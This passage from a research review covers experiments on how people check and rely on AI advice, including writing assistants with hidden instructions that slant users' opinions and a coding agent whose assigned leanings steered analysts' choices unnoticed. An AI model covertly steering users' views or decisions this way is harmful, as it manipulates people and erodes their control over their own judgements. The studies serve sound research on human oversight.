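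*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple ways to help people judge a model they knew was usually right. In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after chatting with a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the model.

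People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and each participant saw only one such question, so the result needs repeating. It is plausible, though, because a good argument for the other answer can give people a reason for doubt they would not have thought of themselves.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model whose answers they were checking. The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74 per cent, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. About 16 hours of research per person therefore produced no better results than accepting every answer. After their research, both groups were also more confident in the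 model's answers, including the wrong ones. People with the list still had to do all the checking themselves, and often fewer than half of its points were likely to lead to the right answer.

### Confidence displays

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence but no evidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower on all of these sentences, so even low scores, which could have made checking easier by showing raters where to look, did not make them suspicious enough.

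Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's answers with a confidence score were more accurate than either the AI alone or unaided people. No group saw the answers without the score, so the experiment cannot show how much the score contributed. They also tried an adaptive display that gave reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high and for both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

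In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. The confidence score therefore narrowed the search for errors, but people still had to read the reviews carefully, because the AI was right on the other 18 of those 25. Someone who rejected every doubtful suggestion would have lost 18 right answers to fix seven wrong ones.

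On other tasks, confidence scores are less informative. A common test measures how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score would do this half the time. Shi and colleagues measured 73 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance.

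Confident errors are a problem even when the score works well. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to raters. A better interface could not have helped raters catch the other 125, because they never saw them.

### Which remedies make checking cheaper

| Remedy | Effect on the work of checking | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
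| Highlighted words or written reasons | Saves little | Less accurate on two of three tasks |
| Route drawn on a large maze | Replaces solving with following a line | Less overreliance |
| Selected quotations without a verdict | Saves the search for evidence | No significant change |
| Two likeliest answers | Saves some work, mainly on long texts | No significant change |
| Confidence score with a verdict | Can show where to look, if the score is informative | Less accurate in fact-checking |
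| Answering first | Adds a step | Less overreliance in one experiment, no benefit in another |
| Arguments for both answers | Adds reading | More accurate in one unplanned analysis, no clear change in fact-checking |
| List of points to look up | Adds research | No overall gain |

The drawn route and the selected quotations most clearly reduced the effort of checking, and neither made people worse at dealing with wrong suggestions. Cognitive forcing and the checklist mainly required more effort, and their results were weaker. The comparison is rough because no experiment tested all these remedies on the same task. A bare verdict saves people the most work, but saving work is not enough if it also gives them a reason to stop checking.

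By this reasoning, a coding assistant that writes the working-days function should do more than explain why the code is correct. It could run the function on a week that contains a public holiday and display the result. A programmer who sees five working days instead of four can spot the mistake without reading twenty lines of code.

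## Experiments on users' opinions, judgement calls and skills

In the experiments described so far, nearly every question had a right answer, so researchers could count the errors people caught. Often there is no single right answer, as when a writer chooses between defensible opinions or an analyst chooses between defensible ways of measuring a farm's productivity. Researchers can still measure a tool's influence on such choices by randomly choosing which side it favours and comparing the users who got each version. To find out how a tool affects people's skills, they can take it away and see how people manage without it.

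### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which showed a continuation in grey whenever they paused. They could accept it a word at a time. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

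Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience probably explains some of this, since the people who finished fastest moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes still moved about half as far, and on average people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

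Their opinions also moved, but less. In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which is small by the usual convention. No group had a neutral assistant, so part of the difference from the unaided group could come from using any assistant, though that would not explain why the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

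Few people noticed the slant. Among writers who shared the view the assistant favoured, 10 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with that view. The split between these groups is approximate because the researchers asked about people's original views only at the end, when the assistant may already have changed them.

The posts already differed in their first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had gradually persuaded people, the posts should have drifted towards its side as they went on. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it.

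Members of the same team later ran two more experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 people in total. They first reported the results in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), and *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of its bias.

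Particle.news' brief summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. These people therefore cannot have been inferring their views only from words they had accepted, though the suggestions may still have influenced what they typed themselves. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which fits the idea that writing matters.

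The team also told some people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but neither approach reduced the shift. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised Williams-Ceci, because both approaches had worked against misinformation in earlier research. One possible reason is that a biased suggestion, unlike a false story, can be a fair argument with nothing in it to disbelieve. The bias then comes from leaving out other arguments, which a warning does not supply.

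People's opinions can also shift when they read AI text without writing anything. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries on four debated topics and found that readers' attitudes and policy support moved towards the summary's stance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but did not have a larger effect on policy support.

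### More uniform writing

An assistant with no political slant can still make people's writing more alike, because it offers everyone the most likely next words. Suppose there are four equally good ways to open a letter. Two writers who choose at random will use the same opening 25 per cent of the time. If the assistant suggests the same opening to both, and each accepts it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random from all four, they will match 37 per cent of the time.

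There is less evidence on whether suggestions make writing more uniform than on whether they shift opinions. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts and used more standard phrases. The findings on length and predictability are correlations, so they could partly reflect who uses suggestions and for what. Doshi and Hauser state a related finding in the title of their 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. If that is right, each writer has good reason to use the tool, and nobody can see the loss of variety in a single text.

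*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that this happens because suggestions appear just as the writer is working out what to say next and anchor the writer's thoughts, making some ideas feel more natural to pursue than others. The paper notes that its evidence is not strictly causal.

### Analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of expert work with a coding agent. Fifty analysts who knew causal inference (methods for working out what caused what from data) spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of the cooperative's members had enrolled in the service. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and otherwise end it, but had not defined productivity.

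The analysts faced four choices on the way to a recommendation:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

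An expert could defend either option in each row, and each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. A fifth flip determined whether the agent favoured expanding the service or ending it. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

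Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts took the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The same rate would result if they followed the agent on 72 per cent of decisions and ignored it on the other 28 per cent, matching its side by chance in half of those. The table shows how much the agent's leaning changed each of the four registered outcomes.

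| Outcome | Effect in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The result is compatible with no effect, and also with one of roughly 35 points. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

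Analysts who had taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. But the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. On 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. People who justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they came from, so the analysts were not necessarily hiding anything, but a manager reading their answers would have had little idea how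 much the agent had contributed.

The trial was small and covered one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. The late registration casts little doubt on the main result, because no reasonable change in the analysis would remove an effect of 72 points. It matters more for the result on the final recommendation, which a small change in the analysis could make significant.

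Unlike most agents, the one in the trial had instructions to take a side. But when the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Suppose two analysts use agents with the same preferences, and each analyst follows the agent's advice 86 per cent of the time. They would make the same four choices about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if both chose at random. A board that hired both analysts as a check could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

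### Whether following a defensible suggestion gives up control

The analysts had formal control throughout, since they could reject anything the agent proposed. It is harder to say whether they also had effective control, because the agent made no wrong proposals for them to notice.

The analysts arguably lost nothing. If two options are equally defensible, letting a competent assistant choose leaves more time to check the code. People defer to colleagues, textbooks and default settings in much the same way. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show that an AI agent has more influence than a person would. Other things can sway experts too. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, made-up listing prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as students, though the estate agents largely denied being influenced.

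The agent may also have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and they did so by choice, according to another 凤凰网 report. They may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways.

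The opposing view is that the board relied on an analyst to judge what productivity should mean for its members, but in most cases a coin flip settled the question. The options were equally defensible statistically, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would have found none in either, but the choice could determine whether farmers kept or lost the service. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert decides what to measure and how to read unclear evidence. In this trial, the experts' own judgement had little influence on those decisions.

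The disagreement is largely about whether the analyst knew there was a choice. An analyst who understands both options and lets the agent pick has delegated the decision and can take it back, but one who never considers the alternative has not decided to delegate. The 39 per cent of decisions on which analysts took no position and asked for no alternatives probably include both cases. The agent rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option, which made analysts less likely to consider it.

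Turner (2026) proposes a practical standard in *AI advice and expert judgment*: before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how its conclusions might change under other choices. An analyst who can do this has kept control even after accepting every suggestion. The trial did not test whether the analysts could do this.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither, and similar designs had mixed results in the experiments on catching errors. Another approach is to run every defensible analysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), one agent lists the possible choices, a second discards invalid ones, a third runs all remaining combinations and a fourth reviews the work. The cooperative's four choices would produce 16 estimates,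 and the board could see how many reached its threshold.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents that were assigned a belief explored the data and then tended to select final analyses that agreed with it. Running every analysis would help with this problem, but someone still has to interpret the estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), prompts that encouraged agents to support a hypothesis barely changed the estimates but reversed one agent's verdict. A user who reads only the agent's conclusion could still be misled, even if all 16 estimates are sound.

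### Learning a new skill with AI

People need skill to judge suggestions, and using a tool may keep them from acquiring it. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

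Engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to catch an assistant's mistakes. The engineers who coded by hand made more errors with Trio and had to fix them, which Anthropic suspects is how they learned.

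Anthropic also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
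| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers who coded by hand. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but people chose their own way of working, and those who were already more interested or more able may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small, with the 86 per cent coming from two people.

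### Persistence after the tool is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the problems and solutions, so participants could get a solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

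| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a better design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. The second experiment tested everyone before the practice began, and the gap in solved problems fell from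 17 points to 6.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. People who mainly asked for hints or clarification skipped 5 per cent and solved 76 per cent, almost the same share as people who never had AI. The few who had access to the assistant but didn't use it did best, solving 89 per cent. All these groups had scored about equally on the initial test, but its three easy problems were only a rough measure of ability and revealed little about motivation. As in the Anthropic trial, the comparison cannot show that hints are better for learning.

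Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more often. After getting answers in seconds, people may find ordinary work slow. They may also have had too little practice to learn what they can do alone. A less worrying possibility is that some were annoyed at losing the assistant and saw no reason to work harder for the same pay. The second and third experiments partly address this, because people without AI also had a sidebar that disappeared. But a page of worked examples or test tips is a smaller loss than a machine that supplies every answer.

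Both research teams tested people soon after practice, so neither measured how long the effects last. The experiments also mostly concern skills people were still learning or practising. Measuring deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, requires longer studies of experienced people, such as the research on endoscopists who use AI at work.

Liu and colleagues summarise two earlier education trials that followed students' learning more directly. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who did coursework with AI had lasting losses in performance. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work partly prevented the harm. The researchers tested that version as a separate condition, so the result is more direct evidence for guided help than the comparisons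 between people who chose to ask for hints and those who chose to ask for answers.

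## Randomised trials in clinics, courts and software work

Randomised field trials can show whether a tool improves real work, but they seldom show whether its users are checking it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is one of the largest randomised trials of assistive AI. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by an AI system called Transpara.

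The AI software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, but radiologists still judged the scans.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
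| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

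Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. In January 2026 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a ratio of 0.88 between the AI-supported group and the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met that test. Because the confidence interval also includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

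The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Many were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and these are worth finding early. Others may have been harmless. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without), so a harmless tumour that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed adds one to both numbers and raises the percentage.

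The important change for human control is that some scans no longer get a second reader. *Performance across different versions* also reports scores for a retrospective group of cancers. Version 1.7, the version number used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the share was similar in Sweden, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone to a single radiologist, with a score that suggested less cause for concern. Only 45 per cent of interval cancers got the top score, though many of them may have been invisible at the time of screening.

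MASAI tested the highlighting and the scores together, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that one radiologist with this software, or two for the riskiest scans, did at least as well as two without it.

### Language models and written cases

The first trials of language-model advice to doctors used written cases, and the results were mixed but often impressive. In Pakistan, 58 physicians took 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. According to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the trial, those who then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who had conventional online resources scored 43 per cent. GPT-4o alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in 31 per cent of cases, which involved warning signs or context that the model seems to have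 missed.

*Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* also found a significant improvement among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, however, describes an earlier trial in which physicians scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Training may explain part of the difference between that result and the Pakistani one, but the trials also used different models, cases and physicians.

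### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Two projects in African clinics tested the same kind of advice with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to continue with the usual electronic records.

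AI Consult automatically sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, which returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal for its urgency. Officers could accept, modify or ignore the advice, and kept control of diagnosis, prescriptions and referrals.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency admission. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the raw difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without.

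Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

Some patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A few such cases among thousands of visits for coughs and fevers would hardly change the average.

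AI Consult clearly improved the notes. Expert reviewers read 2,000 records and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, also reported gains. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean better care.

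The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts, which comes closer than most field trials to measuring how people handle advice. They considered 918 alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers judged 716 of these 1,000 responses unjustified.

Even if officers responded wrongly to every neutral or unsafe alert, at least 634 of the unjustified responses must have been to sound advice. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance. This may be one reason good advice did so little for patients, although officers may have had unrecorded reasons for ignoring an alert.

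### Advice to health workers in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, received comments from a language model and revised their plans. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, and neither plan affected the patient's care.

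Everyone wrote plans both before and after receiving advice, so the researchers did not randomise access to the tool. They randomised the order in which the doctor later judged the two plans, without labels showing which was which. (A software fault prevented this for the first few weeks, so the doctors' ratings come from the last 491 patients or fewer.)

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of cases. The doctors found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which was not significant. Slightly fewer plans had missing medicines, but useless tests became more common.

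The researchers then used GPT-5 to compare each recommendation with the doctor's own plan. The table gives the numbers per 100 patients.

| Effect of following the recommendation | Recommendations | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the plan closer to the doctor's | 198 | 74 | 37% |
| Takes it further away | 132 | 44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |

Health workers were free to reject advice, and the researchers had trained them to adopt only recommendations they agreed with. But they followed good recommendations barely more often than bad ones. They did not follow 66 per cent of the recommendations that would have taken them further from the doctor's plan and 63 per cent of those that would have brought them closer.

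The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, and GPT-5 may have sorted some recommendations wrongly. Laboratory tests provide a check that depends on neither. With the advice, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each set found one additional case. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was to confirm a positive result before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

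Doctors who only read the records rated the advice more favourably than the on-site doctors did. Three academic physicians reviewed the plans of 59 patients, chosen mainly because the on-site doctor had seen serious problems or a large change. They judged that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the on-site doctors saw a reduction of about 4 points, which was not significant. The academics had more training and may have been right, particularly about untreated high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. But the difference is a reason to be cautious about the improved notes in Kenya, because the reviewers there had not met the patients either.

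### A risk score in an American court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk score when setting release conditions for people who had just been arrested. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal record to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge could release the person on a signed promise to return or require cash bail, and could disregard the score.

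In a 2023 paper, Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases and found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

Little change in decisions does not tell us whether the decisions were good. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a partial way round this in 2025, using the same trial. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, with these results:

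| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 570 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released. But the groups were formed at random, so each should contain about the same number of people who would. If the judge released ten more of these people with the score, ten fewer must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. In this example, the score therefore prevented ten mistakes of one kind and caused ten of the other.

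Using the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. They also compared the judge with the score alone. They could only estimate a range for the score's accuracy, because it would have released some people whom the judge did not, and no one knows how those people would have behaved. Even so, the score alone did worse than the judge, and so did a language model.

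This is a rare field comparison of a person alone, a person with a tool, and the tool alone. The judge's decisions with the tool's advice were no worse than the tool's own, but the advice did not improve them. One court and one score are too little evidence to show how other judges would respond. The result also depends on how one weighs a night in jail for a harmless person against a new crime by a released one.

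### Coding assistants

Early trials of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, measured speed and output. In 2023, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported a trial in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript, about half of them with Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without took 161. The trial used a single, self-contained task of the kind such models do well.

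Cui, Demirer and colleagues later combined three trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large manufacturer. Developers with access to Copilot completed about 26 per cent more pull requests, though the estimate was imprecise. The trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested code completion, not agents. The number of pull requests is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

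In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models, but they could still write everything by hand.

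The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer when they used it (the uncertainty range was roughly 2 to 39 per cent longer), but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

These developers checked the AI's work, unlike many participants in laboratory experiments. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, and most said they read every line of AI-written code. The theory of checking effort set out earlier predicts a slowdown if experts who know a project well have to read, reject and repair a lot of mediocre code. But the trial does not show that this was the main cause. METR listed several others, including the size of the projects and knowledge the developers had never written down.

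The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is probably the more lasting result. A developer who feels faster with AI has no unassisted version of the same task to compare with. Programmers' survey estimates of how much time AI saves them may therefore be far too high or far too low.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that it had to change the design. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI among developers who returned from the first trial, and 4 per cent less among new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought both probably understated the benefit.

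The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial will show a saving of 14 per cent.

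Agents also made the time spent on each task harder to measure, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR's first result applies to developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew unusually well, and it can't be used to judge how fast developers work with current agents.

### How repeated exposure spoils the comparison

The tools tested in METR's second trial had changed the developers who were helping to test them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that this is a general problem. If someone alternates between working with and without a tool, their unassisted work may no longer resemble that of someone who never had it.

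Take a doctor who makes the right decision in 80 per cent of cases before ever using a certain tool. Suppose the doctor's accuracy would then develop as follows, with nothing else changing:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never used the tool | 80% |
| Uses the tool for the first time | 88% |
| Uses the tool after six months with it | 86% |
| Works without the tool after six months with it | 76% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate these changes. The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the further change as the person gets used to the tool, here a loss of 2 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, here a gain of 6 points over never having had the tool. The skilling effect is the change in unassisted work, here a loss of 4 points, which would be deskilling.

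A researcher who starts randomising this doctor's cases after six months will compare 86 per cent with the tool against 76 per cent without it and report a gain of 10 points. That overstates the tool's benefit, because using it has made the doctor worse at working unaided.

A trial's estimate can be wrong even if unassisted work never changes. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with a tool more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. A doctor who gets the tool for a random half of cases has only about half the exposure of normal use, and so forms only part of this habit. Suppose the full habit adds 20 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. In a long trial that gives people the tool half the time, the habit adds only 10 points. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.8 points, since it helps in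 nine cases out of ten and hurts in the tenth, so the trial understates the tool's eventual benefit by 8 points.

But in the same model, people would also catch fewer of the tool's errors in normal use than during the trial. For a yes-or-no decision, the catch rate would be 10 percentage points lower. A hospital could therefore get better results than it expected after adopting the tool, even while its doctors were becoming worse at stopping the tool's mistakes.

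Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and others lose it at staggered times. Researchers can then detect habituation by comparing new users with established ones, and loss of skill by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. In simulations where people increasingly agreed with the tool, the design needed at least about 175 people when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak, to estimate the overall effect more accurately than a trial that randomised each decision. The median trial in their review had 89 people.

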